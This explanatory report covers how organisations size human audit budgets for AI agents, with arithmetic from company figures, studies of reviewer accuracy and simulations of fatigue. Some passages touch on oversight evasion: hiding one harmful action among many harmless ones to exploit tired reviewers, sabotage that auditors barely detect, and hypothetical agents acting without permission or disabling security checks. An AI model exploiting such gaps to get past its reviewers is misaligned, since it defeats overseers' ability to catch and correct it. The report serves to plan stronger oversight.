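# Human audit budgets and spot-check rates for AI agents

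## What a human audit budget is and how to state one

A human audit budget is the amount of human checking available for AI agents' work in a given period. Agents produce far more work than people can read, so whoever runs them has to decide how much of it people will check. An organisation can state the budget in hours, as a number of items or as a share of all items. Research on AI supervision usually states it as a percentage, but a manager hiring reviewers needs hours. Converting between the two takes one line of arithmetic, and most of the difficulty is in getting the numbers that go into it.

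### Agents and the records they leave

An agent is an AI model that carries out a task by taking many steps with tools, such as running code or editing files. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and stops, an agent plans how to reach a goal and then carries out the plan, so the person who sets the goal delegates the choice of method as well as the work. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, Passi and Singh treat this as a major reason agents are harder to supervise than earlier automated systems.

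An action is one step an agent takes that affects something outside the model, such as running a command, changing a file or sending an email. Anthropic calls these "decisions" in its published figures. A transcript is the full record of one agent session, including the actions, their results and, where the system logs it, the model's reasoning. OpenAI calls this a "trajectory". The usual measure of the amount of agent work, as opposed to the number of steps, is the agent-hour, which is one agent running for one hour. Ten agents running from nine to five make 80 agent-hours.

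Transcripts get long quickly. Passi and Singh describe a test in which researchers asked Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, which two U.S. cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log came to 7,230 words, which takes about half an hour to read at 240 words a minute. Even then, the reader may not be able to tell why an agent picked a particular tool or changed its approach halfway.

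The total is that amount multiplied by the number of agents at work. Anthropic alone had about 30,000 running at any one time in August 2026, according to company figures cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026). *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), a review of research on human supervision, concludes that agents produce intermediate steps faster than people can meaningfully review them. Slowing the agents to reading speed would solve this, but it would also remove most of the reason for using them.

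*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes oversight demand, which is how much supervision the work needs, from oversight capacity, which is the ability to supply it and includes human labour, expertise and monitoring tools. Automation can raise demand and reduce capacity, since automated researchers generate more code and experiments per hour while the company may employ fewer people who could check them. It can also make oversight easier, because agents leave far more complete records than human employees do, and automating routine work could free people to review. The net effect depends partly on what companies do with the time they save. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* predicts that human review will become the bottleneck in AI development if people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it.

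For now, human oversight is limited mainly by time. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before the output becomes too difficult for experts to follow. An audit budget only makes sense while time is the main limit, because adding hours would achieve nothing if experts couldn't judge the work however long they spent reading it.

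Companies use monitors to cover much of the agent activity that people don't review. A monitor is an automated system, usually an AI model, that reads agents' activity and flags what looks wrong. Passing a flagged item to a person is called escalation. Monitors are cheap enough to run over almost all activity, leaving people to review a small selection. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that this selection is less than 0.01% of internal agent activity at the leading companies.

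### What a percentage stands for, and what it omits

Experimental studies of AI supervision often let a trusted person check a small, fixed share of an agent's actions, called the audit rate, which is commonly one to a few percent. The share is small because human review is highly reliable but too expensive for more than a small fraction of actions, as the textbook chapter *AI Safety Atlas Chapter 5* (2025) explains.

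In an experiment, the audit rate represents limited human labour. Researchers testing a method of supervision need a rule that stops it from relying on unlimited human help, and a cap of 1% does that. It also lets them compare a test on 200 tasks with a test on 2,000. The same 1% causes problems when a company uses it as a staffing plan. The *AI Safety Atlas* chapter defines the audit budget as the percentage of actions that can realistically receive human review, and whether 1% is realistic depends on several things that the percentage leaves out.

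An audit budget should include the unit being sampled, because a 1% audit rate can refer to actions or transcripts. Suppose agents run 100 sessions a day with 100 actions in each. If every action has a 1% chance of being checked, reviewers will check about 100 actions a day, spread across about 63 of the 100 transcripts. If they check 1% of transcripts instead, they will read one session from beginning to end and leave the other 99 unopened.

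They also find different problems. In the biology laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. Its answer fell within the permitted margin of error. The researchers found only when they went back over the procedure that the agent had used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly's speed happened to be close to the group's average. A check of the final numbers would have passed this work, and a check of any one command quite possibly would have too.

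The unit can be much larger than a transcript. Bodkin and colleagues propose audits in which people explain AI-assisted research to an independent examiner, who judges whether they understand it. Their unit is the "contribution", a piece of work with a purpose, such as a completed experiment or a change to how a company trains its models. One contribution may include hundreds of agent runs, so auditing one percent of contributions is a very different workload from auditing one percent of commands.

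The budget also depends on how long each check takes. At the same audit rate, half-hour checks take ten times as much reviewer time as three-minute checks. Reviewer skill matters at least as much but is harder to quantify, and not everyone with time to review has enough of it. Mitchell and colleagues point out that to approve an agent's step properly, a reviewer has to assess it as an expert in the task would, while keeping track of the agent's plan and what it has already done.

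Research on containing untrustworthy models commonly assumes that a human check of an attack always exposes it. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out this assumption and replaces it with a check whose accuracy depends on how well reviewers have kept up their skills. Safety can then decline even if the audit budget and the monitor stay the same. The catch probability is the chance that a reviewer who checks a bad item recognises it as bad. Setting it to 100% is a reasonable simplification in an experiment about something else, but a real team needs to measure it.

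The last omission is the total. One percent of an unknown number is an unknown number.

### When the check happens and how the item is chosen

The survey *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes two ways of checking an agent's actions as common. In one, the agent pauses at each potentially consequential step until a person confirms it. In the other, the agent acts and a person inspects the results afterwards. Many systems combine the two by letting the agent run until it reaches something risky, such as an irreversible operation or sensitive data, and then halting for a human.

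Only a check before the agent acts can prevent harm, but the agent then has to wait for the reviewer's answer. The budget also has to cover a reviewer on duty whenever agents are running. Staffing one desk around the clock takes 8,760 hours a year. If a full-time reviewer does 1,800 hours of review a year, the desk needs nearly five of them, even if it receives only a few dozen requests a day. Reviewers who check afterwards can work through a queue during office hours.

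In a middle case, the agent keeps working while its request waits for an answer. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a rejection may then arrive after later steps have built on the action. It recommends putting human checkpoints where the evidence shows that stepping in can still change the outcome.

Checking beforehand also wears people out. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users who face repeated permission requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. A company could log thousands of approvals a day with very little checking. When given the choice, people seem to prefer reviewing finished work. The software developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) rarely watched their agents in real time and talked mostly about reviewing the output. The study's explanation is that they gave agents small, simple tasks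 that finished quickly, so the habit may not suit an agent that runs overnight.

A random spot check examines an item drawn by chance, so that every item has a known probability of being checked. Targeted review examines an item chosen because something, often a monitor's flag, marked it as suspicious or important. If the flags are any good, an hour of targeted review finds more problems than an hour of spot checks, but it doesn't show what the monitor missed. If reviewers find ten bad items among 100 flagged ones, there could still be no bad items among the unflagged ones, or a thousand. For this reason, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* includes sampled review of unflagged cases among the things human owners need. The *AI Safety Atlas* chapter mentions another advantage of random selection, which is that a model cannot predict which of its actions a person will check.

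Most serious proposals combine discretionary and random audits. Bodkin and colleagues would give auditors wide discretion to pick work that looks important, novel or poorly reviewed, but would reserve some audits for random selection so that trends over time are meaningful. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) has the user set the share of errors that may go unaudited, and an algorithm then looks for the lowest audit rate that stays within that limit. This is a sensible way to think about a budget because it starts from the errors an organisation can tolerate, but the organisation still has to find experts with enough time to do the audits.

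### From a rate to hours

The basic formula is:

**hours = number of items × audit rate × minutes per check ÷ 60**

If the items cover one month, dividing the hours by 150 gives the number of full-time reviewers, since one reviewer working 1,800 hours a year works 150 hours a month.

In a hypothetical example, agents perform 10,000 actions a day, reviewers audit 1% of them, and each check takes three minutes. That makes 100 checks a day, which take 5 hours. If the agents run every day, the checks take 150 hours over a 30-day month, the equivalent of one full-time reviewer. This total covers only the checks, not second opinions or follow-up on what the reviewer finds.

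So "1%", "100 checks a day", "5 hours a day" and "one reviewer" all describe the same budget, though 1% sounds like a token effort and 100 checks a day sounds like a tedious job. More importantly, the four descriptions stop being equivalent when the agents' output grows, and it then matters which one the organisation promised to keep.

| Actions per day | Hours per day at a 1% rate | Full-time reviewers at a 1% rate | Rate that one reviewer can sustain |
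|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5 | 1 | 1% |
| 20,000 | 10 | 2 | 0.5% |
| 100,000 | 50 | 10 | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 500 | 100 | 0.01% |

The table keeps the three-minute check and the 30-day month. If the audit percentage is fixed, the number of reviewers needed grows with the number of agent actions. At a million actions a day, auditing 1% takes 100 people. If the staff is fixed instead, the percentage they can audit shrinks as actions increase. The *AI Safety Atlas* chapter gives the example that raising the audit rate from 0.1% to 1% may add little safety at a significant cost. At 100,000 actions a day, that increase would require ten reviewers instead of one.

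A budget stated as a number of audits per period does not grow with the amount of work. Bodkin and colleagues use this kind of budget in their proposal and work through an example with 17 audits a quarter. They suggest ninety minutes as a possible limit for each audit meeting, so an auditor who attended all 17 would spend at most 25.5 hours a quarter in meetings, not counting preparation. If the research staff and their agents complete twice as many contributions the following year, 17 audits a quarter will cover half the share they covered before.

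That reduction can happen without anyone deciding on it. If the output of the agents in the first example doubled every six months, a reviewer who covers 1% of it today and keeps working five hours a day would cover 0.25% in a year and about 0.06% in two. Keeping the rate at 1% would take four reviewers after one year and sixteen after two.

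## Counting what the agents do

The examples above began with a round number of actions per day. A real organisation has to get that number from its logs, and it first has to decide what counts as one item.

### Choosing a unit

Actions are the smallest of the usual units and the easiest to count, because the software that carries out an agent's commands can log each one. The total depends on what is logged. In *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) consider a bank that wants a full record of its agents' work. It would have to log every model call, reasoning step, tool use and exchange between agents, which they expect to be impractically expensive. Only some of those events affect anything outside the model. A company that counts all of them will report a much larger total than one that counts only actions, and reviewing 1% of them will take many more checks for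 the same work.

A bigger difficulty is that a reviewer usually can't judge a sampled action without knowing its context. The same command to delete a folder may clear away temporary files that the agent made ten minutes earlier, or it may delete the only copy of a colleague's results. To tell which, the reviewer has to find out what the user asked for, where the folder came from and whether the agent had looked inside it. A few actions are wrong in any context, such as posting a password on a public website, but a simple automated rule can search for those. For most other actions, the reviewer has to read a stretch of transcript, so the time for one check has to include that reading.

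This only works if the log connects each action to its session. Anthropic ran into this problem when it studied how independently agents work. According to jc-aiwiki, an online summary of that research, data from Anthropic's public API (the interface through which customers' software uses its models) covered thousands of customers, but only as single tool calls that nobody could reassemble into sessions. Data from Claude Code, its coding agent, included whole sessions but covered only that product.

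Transcripts include most of the context for an agent's actions, so they are the better unit for judging how it behaved. But they vary enormously in length, and a simple random draw ignores this. Suppose 90 sessions contain 10 actions each and 10 contain 1,000 each. The long sessions hold 92% of the actions, but a reviewer who picks one transcript at random has only a 10% chance of getting a long one. Choosing transcripts with probability proportional to their length corrects this, though the average check then takes longer.

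Agent-hours are useful for planning. If a company knows how many agent-hours it will run next quarter and how many actions an agent takes per hour, it can estimate the total number of actions. But an hour is a poor unit for review, because it may contain one long wait or several hundred commands, and it can begin and end in the middle of a task.

A finished project, such as one of the contributions that Bodkin and colleagues propose to audit, is closest to what the organisation cares about. But counting only finished projects leaves out the large amount of work that agents attempt and abandon. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that agents completed 46% of those tasks on their own, and 35% of tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. In the other cases the agents needed help or failed, and an agent that fails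 a task can still delete something while attempting it.

### Anthropic's figures for August 2026

The figure of 30,000 agents mentioned earlier comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026. The newspaper Mint reported that these agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform. Anthropic also analysed more than 1 billion agent decisions that month, or about 32 million a day.

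August has 744 hours, so 30,000 agents working around the clock would run for about 22 million agent-hours. At that total, 1 billion decisions works out to about 45 per agent-hour, or one every 80 seconds.

This assumes that 30,000 is an average over nights and weekends as well as office hours, which is the natural reading of "at any one time". If it were the average for just ten busy hours on each of August's 21 working days, the total would be 6.3 million agent-hours, with about 160 decisions per agent-hour. The number of decisions is the same either way, so it is a safer base for setting an audit rate on actions.

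The number of transcripts is harder to establish. A second Anthropic monitor, which reads transcripts after the agents have acted, flags roughly 100,000 a week. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* gives the flag rate as one to two transcripts per thousand. Pistillo and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research combined these figures to infer a total of roughly 50 to 100 million transcripts a week.

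The inference is sound arithmetic, but it fits awkwardly with the decision count. August had 4.4 weeks, so the comparison works out as follows.

| | At two flags per 1,000 | At one flag per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts per week | 50 million | 100 million |
| Transcripts in August | 221 million | 443 million |
| Decisions per transcript | 4.5 | 2.3 |
| Agent time per transcript | 6 minutes | 3 minutes |

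An average of two to five decisions is very low for a session in which an agent is supposed to be doing research or engineering. "More than 1 billion" means the total could be higher, but even 2 billion decisions would raise the average only to between five and nine.

One possible explanation is that the figures cover different groups of agents. The billion decisions came from research and engineering agents. If the second monitor also reads transcripts from agents that do other work, such as answering questions for the sales team, then dividing one total by the other gives a meaningless average. Pistillo and colleagues interpret the flag figures as covering only the most-used internal platform, but that platform could host many kinds of agent.

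Alternatively, most sessions may be that short. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* covers an Anthropic study in which the median uninterrupted stretch of work by Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, while one stretch in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. Anthropic also found that people intervened in its internal Claude Code sessions 3.3 times on average in December 2025, down from 5.4 in August 2025. If each intervention starts a new stretch, a session has about four stretches of 45 seconds, or three minutes in total, which closely matches the table. This is weak evidence, though, because the median doesn't reflect the long sessions that contain much of the work, and the data are more than half a year older than the table's August figures.

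This uncertainty affects how many transcripts a 1% audit would cover. If the average transcript contained an hour of agent time, 30,000 agents would produce about 5 million transcripts a week, and a 1% sample would be 50,000. At 100 million, the top of the range that Pistillo and colleagues infer, the sample would be 1 million. Anthropic could resolve this by publishing the number of transcripts. Until it does, 50 to 100 million is best treated as a rough estimate that could be too high by a factor of ten or more.

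*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Many of the 30,000 agents were probably running in the background, outside the sessions that Wilmers and colleagues counted. If all 22 million agent-hours were interactive, employees would have worked 3.7 million hours that month, which would take about 25,000 people at 150 hours each. An audit that drew only from interactive sessions would probably miss most of the agents' activity.

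### OpenAI's runtime figures

OpenAI has disclosed a ratio instead of a number of agents. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour in mid-August. Before June, the agents' total runtime had been less than total human labour.

An agent-workday is eight hours of runtime. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* calculates that 3.1 agent-workdays come to 24.8 agent-hours for every eight-hour human day. Several agents run at the same time, so this doesn't mean that any one agent did three days' work in a day.

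By the time of the company's November report, the ratio had risen to 5.7, or 45.6 agent-hours per human workday. The date of this second measurement is uncertain, but mid-October is more likely than November 2026, the month the report appeared and the date Pistillo and colleagues give. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report uses October figures for spending on agents. The Russian news site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), dates the figures on how many agents researchers run in parallel to mid-October, though it doesn't date the 5.7 itself.

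If the second figure is from mid-October, the rise from 3.1 to 5.7 since mid-August means that agent runtime per human workday was doubling about every ten weeks, or about every fifteen weeks if the figure is from mid-November. Two measurements don't establish a trend, but both doubling times are much shorter than the six months in the earlier example.

Spending rose even faster than runtime. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart on which the median researcher's daily spending on agents, at customer prices, rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. TechRadar gives $1,500 for September and $2,400 for October. The median therefore quadrupled in about two months, while runtime across the whole organisation rose by 84%. Some of the gap may come from more expensive models, or from comparing a median with a total. If the agents are also producing more text per hour,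 each agent-hour now takes longer to review. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reports that the typical research employee's output rose 124-fold between December and the September report, from a very low starting point.

Use is also uneven. Researchers at the 90th percentile spent $23,000 a day in October, almost ten times the median. A random sample of actions would probably come mostly from the agents of a fairly small group of heavy users, and someone whose agents take few but sensitive actions might hardly appear in it.

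At OpenAI's ratio of 5.7 agent-workdays per person, 1,000 research staff working a full day would account for 45,600 agent-hours a day, or about 960,000 in a month with 21 working days. At Anthropic's estimate of 45 decisions per agent-hour, that is about 43 million actions a month. Anthropic's rate is the weakest part of this calculation, because OpenAI's agents may do different work and the two companies may count running time differently. A company could replace it with its own rate by counting the actions in a few hundred randomly chosen agent-hours from its logs.

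### The Navier–Stokes run

A single project can add a lot to these totals. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe how fluids flow. Pistillo and colleagues note that the company ran around 10,000 coordinated agents for 88 hours to find the solution, generating 130 billion tokens.

A token is a unit of text that a language model reads and writes. It may be a short word, part of a longer one or a punctuation mark, and in ordinary English it averages about three quarters of a word. Mathematics and computer code usually take more tokens for the same number of words. Companies track tokens closely because they charge for them, and the count gives a fair idea of how much text a reviewer would have to read. It doesn't show how many actions an agent took, because an agent can write thousands of tokens of reasoning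 before it runs one command.

The run amounted to 880,000 agent-hours in less than four days, about 4% of the estimate for Anthropic in all of August. Each of the 10,000 agents produced an average of 148,000 tokens an hour, which would be about 110,000 words of ordinary prose, the length of a long novel.

All of this counts as one item if the unit is a finished project. People can accept that item without reading most of the record, because a computer checked the proof. But the check only establishes that the mathematics is correct. The proof would still have passed if one of the agents had used a computer system without permission while looking for the answer. Finding that out would require searching the records of at least 10,000 agents, which Pistillo and colleagues estimate would take people thousands of years to read in full.

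### How the counts can mislead

Agents can start other agents, known as subagents, to do parts of a job. One request from a person may then produce one transcript or thirty, depending on whether the company files the subagents' work separately. OpenAI includes subagents in its figures on how many agents researchers run at once. Its September report doesn't mention them in connection with runtime, but eWeek, citing the site MLQ, reports that the runtime figures include them too. A company can count subagents separately or not, as long as it samples from the same list it counted. It also has to keep the link to the parent session. If a subagent followed an instruction to switch off a security check, the reviewer would need the parent's transcript to learn where the instruction came from.

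Idle time inflates agent-hours. Pistillo and colleagues quote an Anthropic statement that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. If the 30,000 agents include those that are waiting, only about 6,000 are active at a given moment. August would then have 4.5 million active agent-hours with about 220 decisions in each, or one every 16 seconds. That seems a more natural pace for a coding agent than one every 80 seconds, but it doesn't prove that the count includes waiting agents. There are 1 billion decisions to review in either case. Multiplying total hours by an action rate observed while agents were busy would overstate the volume fivefold.

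Both companies' figures understate the true volumes. Anthropic's cover its most-used internal platform, and OpenAI says that its measurements include most but not all use of coding agents. The missing activity may also differ from the rest, because new or experimental tools are the most likely to be absent from the logs and may have the fewest safeguards. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a "researcher", including managers and people who build infrastructure, so the average for those who do research all day could be well above 5.7. Neither company's figures include the agents that its customers run.

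Srikumar and Nguyen point out that even a basic count may be difficult outside the AI companies, because the records of what agents did aren't all on one server. In their bank example, several organisations would each hold part of the record without sharing it. The bank might know how many customers its agents had dealt with but not how many actions the agents took to do it.

Even a complete count of agent-hours would not measure the stakes of the work. An hour spent watching a training run and an hour spent rewriting the code that trains the next model each count as one agent-hour. Mink similarly points out in *OpenAI’s research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage* that runtime measures how long agents run, not how much useful research they produce. There is some evidence that the average hour has become more consequential, a change that agent-hours alone would not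 show. Srikumar and Nguyen report that between November 2024 and February 2026, tools for directly changing things, for instance by editing files or making payments, rose from 27% to 65% of the tools that agents use.

Counting each kind of action separately helps a company check rare kinds that a random sample would mostly miss. Suppose agents take a billion actions in a month, and 1,000 of them change the monitoring system's settings. A 1% random sample would contain 10 million actions, far more than any company could check by hand, and only about ten of them would be changes to the monitor. If the company counted those changes separately, people could check all 1,000.

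## Timing one human check

A check is adequate if it is reasonably likely to catch a problem. It takes at least as long as reading the agent's record. The reviewer may also have to open the files the agent changed, or redo a calculation, to find out whether the record is true.

### Reading speed

*How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. Most read between 175 and 300, and people reading English as a second language are slower. Speed also depends on the reader's purpose. Brysbaert describes an older theory by the reading researcher Carver, which put scanning for a particular word at 650 words a minute, normal reading at 300 and reading to learn at 200. Brysbaert considers 300 too high for normal reading, so Carver's other speeds may be too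 high as well.

These speeds are for prose, but an agent's transcript also contains code, file names, error messages and pages of nearly identical output. A reviewer can skip the repetition but will probably slow down for the code, so 238 words a minute is only a rough guide.

Even this rough guide rules out reading everything. At 0.75 words per token, the reading time for the Navier–Stokes run works out as follows:

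- 130 billion tokens × 0.75 = 97.5 billion words
- 97.5 billion words ÷ 238 words a minute = 410 million minutes, or about 6.8 million hours
- 6.8 million hours ÷ 880,000 agent-hours = nearly 8 hours of reading per agent-hour

At 1,800 hours a year, one full-time reviewer would need about 3,800 years to read the run. Pistillo and colleagues estimate 3,500 to 4,500 years, which is consistent with a working year of about 1,950 to 1,500 hours. Reading speed makes a bigger difference, since reading the run would take about 3,000 years at 300 words a minute and 5,200 at 175. Brysbaert cites research showing that nobody can read faster than 1,000 words a minute without a severe loss of understanding, and even at that speed it would take 900 years.

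The true reading time could be longer. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the 130 billion tokens are only what the agents wrote. A reviewer would also need to see some of what the agents read, such as web pages and program output. OpenAI also moved agents over from other problems partway through, so fewer than 10,000 may have been running at the start. In that case, the total would be less than 880,000 agent-hours, and each agent-hour would contain more text.

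Reading only the agents' messages would take much less time than reading everything. The agents sent 2.7 million messages while solving the problem. At an assumed 30 seconds each, reading them would take 22,500 hours, or a year's work for 12 or 13 full-time reviewers. But an agent that had done something it shouldn't might not mention it in a message.

Nearly 8 hours per agent-hour is probably near the top of the range for agents in general. These agents were working on a very hard mathematical problem and wrote almost continuously, whereas coding agents spend much of their time waiting.

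### Checking a short task

The best measurements of how long people take to check an agent's work, and how much they miss, come from much smaller jobs. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies of Magentic-UI, a system that carries out tasks in a web browser and shows the user a list of the agent's steps, with summaries and screenshots. Each study had twelve participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

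In the first study, participants had the agent do three jobs at once: add a pizza to an online order, save a website's tuna appetiser recipes to a file, and work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. They could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser and try again. Of the 31 completed attempts, 16 produced a wrong result, including 10 of the 12 aquarium calculations.

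The errors were small but they mattered. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent estimated the youth ticket price because it couldn't find it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. Another participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to the food order and believed it, although the basket contained two. Someone else saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website but trusted it anyway.

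Participants found the step-by-step record long and repetitive, so the second study tested three kinds of summary: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to screenshots, and a checklist of the requirements for a correct answer and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants, eight of whom had taken part in the first study, judged whether the answers to finished tasks were correct. They recognised 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist.

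The checklist was also the slowest, at almost nine minutes per task compared with six and a half for the others. The comparison is rough because each summary came with different tasks and the times include participants thinking aloud. Participants' explanations are more informative than the times. Those who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable, and the flowchart showed the process most prominently.

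For the third study, the researchers built the checklist into the full record and linked each requirement to the evidence for it. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished tasks, four with a version of the ordinary display and four with the new interface. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants could search the web freely, and a timer turned red after five minutes but didn't stop them.

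| | Ordinary display | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per check | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Wrong answers recognised as wrong | 13 of 24 (54%) | 13 of 24 (54%) |
| Average time when recognising a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.6 | 4.8 |

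People missed the same number of wrong answers with the faster new interface as with the ordinary display, according to counts derived from the percentages and averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues published. Accuracy rose slightly because participants rejected two correct answers with the ordinary display and none with the new one. With only twelve participants, the differences in time, accuracy and confidence could all be due to chance.

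The interface put a green tick beside each requirement the agent had recorded as met, even when that record was wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that these ticks may have added to participants' false confidence, though they didn't test this separately. Participants also tended to check the parts that were easy to verify, such as arithmetic, while missing an error elsewhere. Better links help a reviewer find an agent's evidence faster, but they do little to reveal a source that the agent never opened.

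The third study gives a rough catch probability of 54% for a check of about four minutes. This figure applies to honest mistakes on short web tasks by an agent running on GPT-5, a 2025 model. A stronger model's errors may be rarer and harder to see, and an agent trying to hide something would presumably be even harder to catch.

### Checking a research project

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The researchers who wrote those papers then graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission, and confidently rejected both results. Grading took days, even though these reviewers had already spent months on the same questions. The Princeton-led team gives the grading time as one reason for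 studying only two papers.

Finding out what had gone wrong took longer. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that members of the team spent over a hundred hours analysing the agents' logs, an average of at least 50 hours per run. Each run lasted up to 144 hours, so each hour of running time took at least 20 minutes to analyse on average.

The logs contained information missing from the finished papers. For example, both agents had given up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours, and both finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent. The team wanted a full diagnosis, but many audits need less. A reviewer checking only whether an agent had invented its data could probably stop much sooner.

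Academic peer review is a quicker way to check a research project, but reviewers often disagree. Kirgis and colleagues describe experiments at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in which two committees judged the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. NeurIPS doesn't expect reviewers to verify every line, so these figures show how much reviewers agree after reading a paper's main arguments.

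More access to the underlying work doesn't solve the problem if time is short. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), 25 auditors had 90 minutes per research project and did little better than chance. Their AUROC was 0.59, meaning that they rated a sabotaged project as more suspicious than an honest one about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

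The time for one check also excludes the time a reviewer spends learning beforehand. Bodkin and colleagues expect auditors at an AI company to need an introduction to its systems, methods and standards, like the one new technical staff receive. For an outside auditor who checks only a few projects, this introduction could take longer than the checks.

### Tired reviewers and rare faults

The participants in the browser studies worked for an hour. A full-time reviewer would do the same thing all day, and approval fatigue is a good reason to expect accuracy to fall. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes another: people come to trust automated output and stop forming their own view of the task. It also warns that this can go unnoticed for a long time before a failure reveals it.

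Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated what fatigue could do to a system in which an agent's risky actions wait for human approval. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes up to a certain number of checks, called the capacity. After that, each further check lowers the chance of catching a dangerous action by two percentage points, until it reaches a floor of 20%:

**catch probability = 1 − 0.02 × (checks beyond capacity), but never below 0.2**

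Turan applied this to 125 agent actions, most of them deliberately hard to judge. With a capacity of 25 checks, sending every action to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through. Sending only the riskiest 64% of actions lowered that to 42%. Asking for fewer approvals improved safety because the reviewer was less tired when a dangerous action arrived.

An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one harmful action among many harmless ones. In a simulation where the system sent 88% of routine actions for approval, 50 harmless actions gave the harmful one a 40% chance of getting through.

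These results follow from the fatigue curve, which Turan assumed rather than fitted to data. The curve still shows how much fatigue could matter. At three minutes per check, a reviewer does 160 checks in eight hours. With a capacity of 25 and no recovery during the day, the average catch probability over those checks would be about 42%. A real reviewer might tire much more slowly and recover after lunch, but would probably miss some errors even at the start of the day.

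Reviewers may also disagree about which actions are bad. Turan had an AI model label the same 125 actions three times, each time playing a reviewer with a different attitude to risk. The cautious reviewer labeled 45 actions safe, and the pragmatic one labeled 87 safe. Human reviewers may agree more or less than this, but a company still has to decide which actions count as bad before it can measure a catch probability.

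The rarity of harmful actions is a separate problem. Half of the answers in the third browser study were wrong, so participants had good reason to stay suspicious. Someone doing random spot checks at an AI company might see thousands of harmless actions before a harmful one, and after a few weeks would reasonably expect the next action to be harmless too. The study's 54% is therefore probably too high for random spot checks, though by how much is unknown.

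Airport security has a similar problem, since almost no bags contain weapons. Pistillo and colleagues point out that the U.S. Transportation Security Administration projects images of fake weapons onto screeners' live X-ray displays and records how often the screeners spot them. They recommend a comparable test for AI companies, in which testers place known flaws in agents' work. Such tests exist for AI monitors, but Pistillo and colleagues say nobody has published one for the people who review what the monitors flag. They expect reviewers to do better on even these tests than in their ordinary work, because people behave differently when they suspect a test.

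### Code review when output doubles

Software companies have years of records on human review, because programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, a proposal that colleagues can examine before it becomes part of the shared code. These records show when a review began and ended, but not how long the reviewer spent reading, since a pull request can sit open overnight.

Studies show that people examine AI-written code less closely as its volume grows. Bodkin and colleagues found that in leading open-source AI projects, output rose while human review comments per line of code fell. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most open-source pull requests written by people working with AI closed without any explicit review. Contributors who didn't own the code they were changing got their AI-assisted work approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did.

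The most detailed evidence comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one mid-sized software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of completed pull requests per engineer, and by April 2026 the firm had roughly reached it. Total pull request volume had risen 3.1-fold since early 2025, while the number of reviewers had risen only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review.

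The firm coped mainly by using automated review. The share of pull requests that received an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share with any human review fell from 89% to 68% and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but silent approvals roughly doubled. This suggests that the amount of careful review stayed about the same while the amount of code grew. It doesn't prove that silent approvers stopped checking, since some of them have read every line.

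The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly, though it should have risen if less careful review were letting more bad code through. There was also no clear sign of extra bug fixes in the two weeks after AI-written changes.

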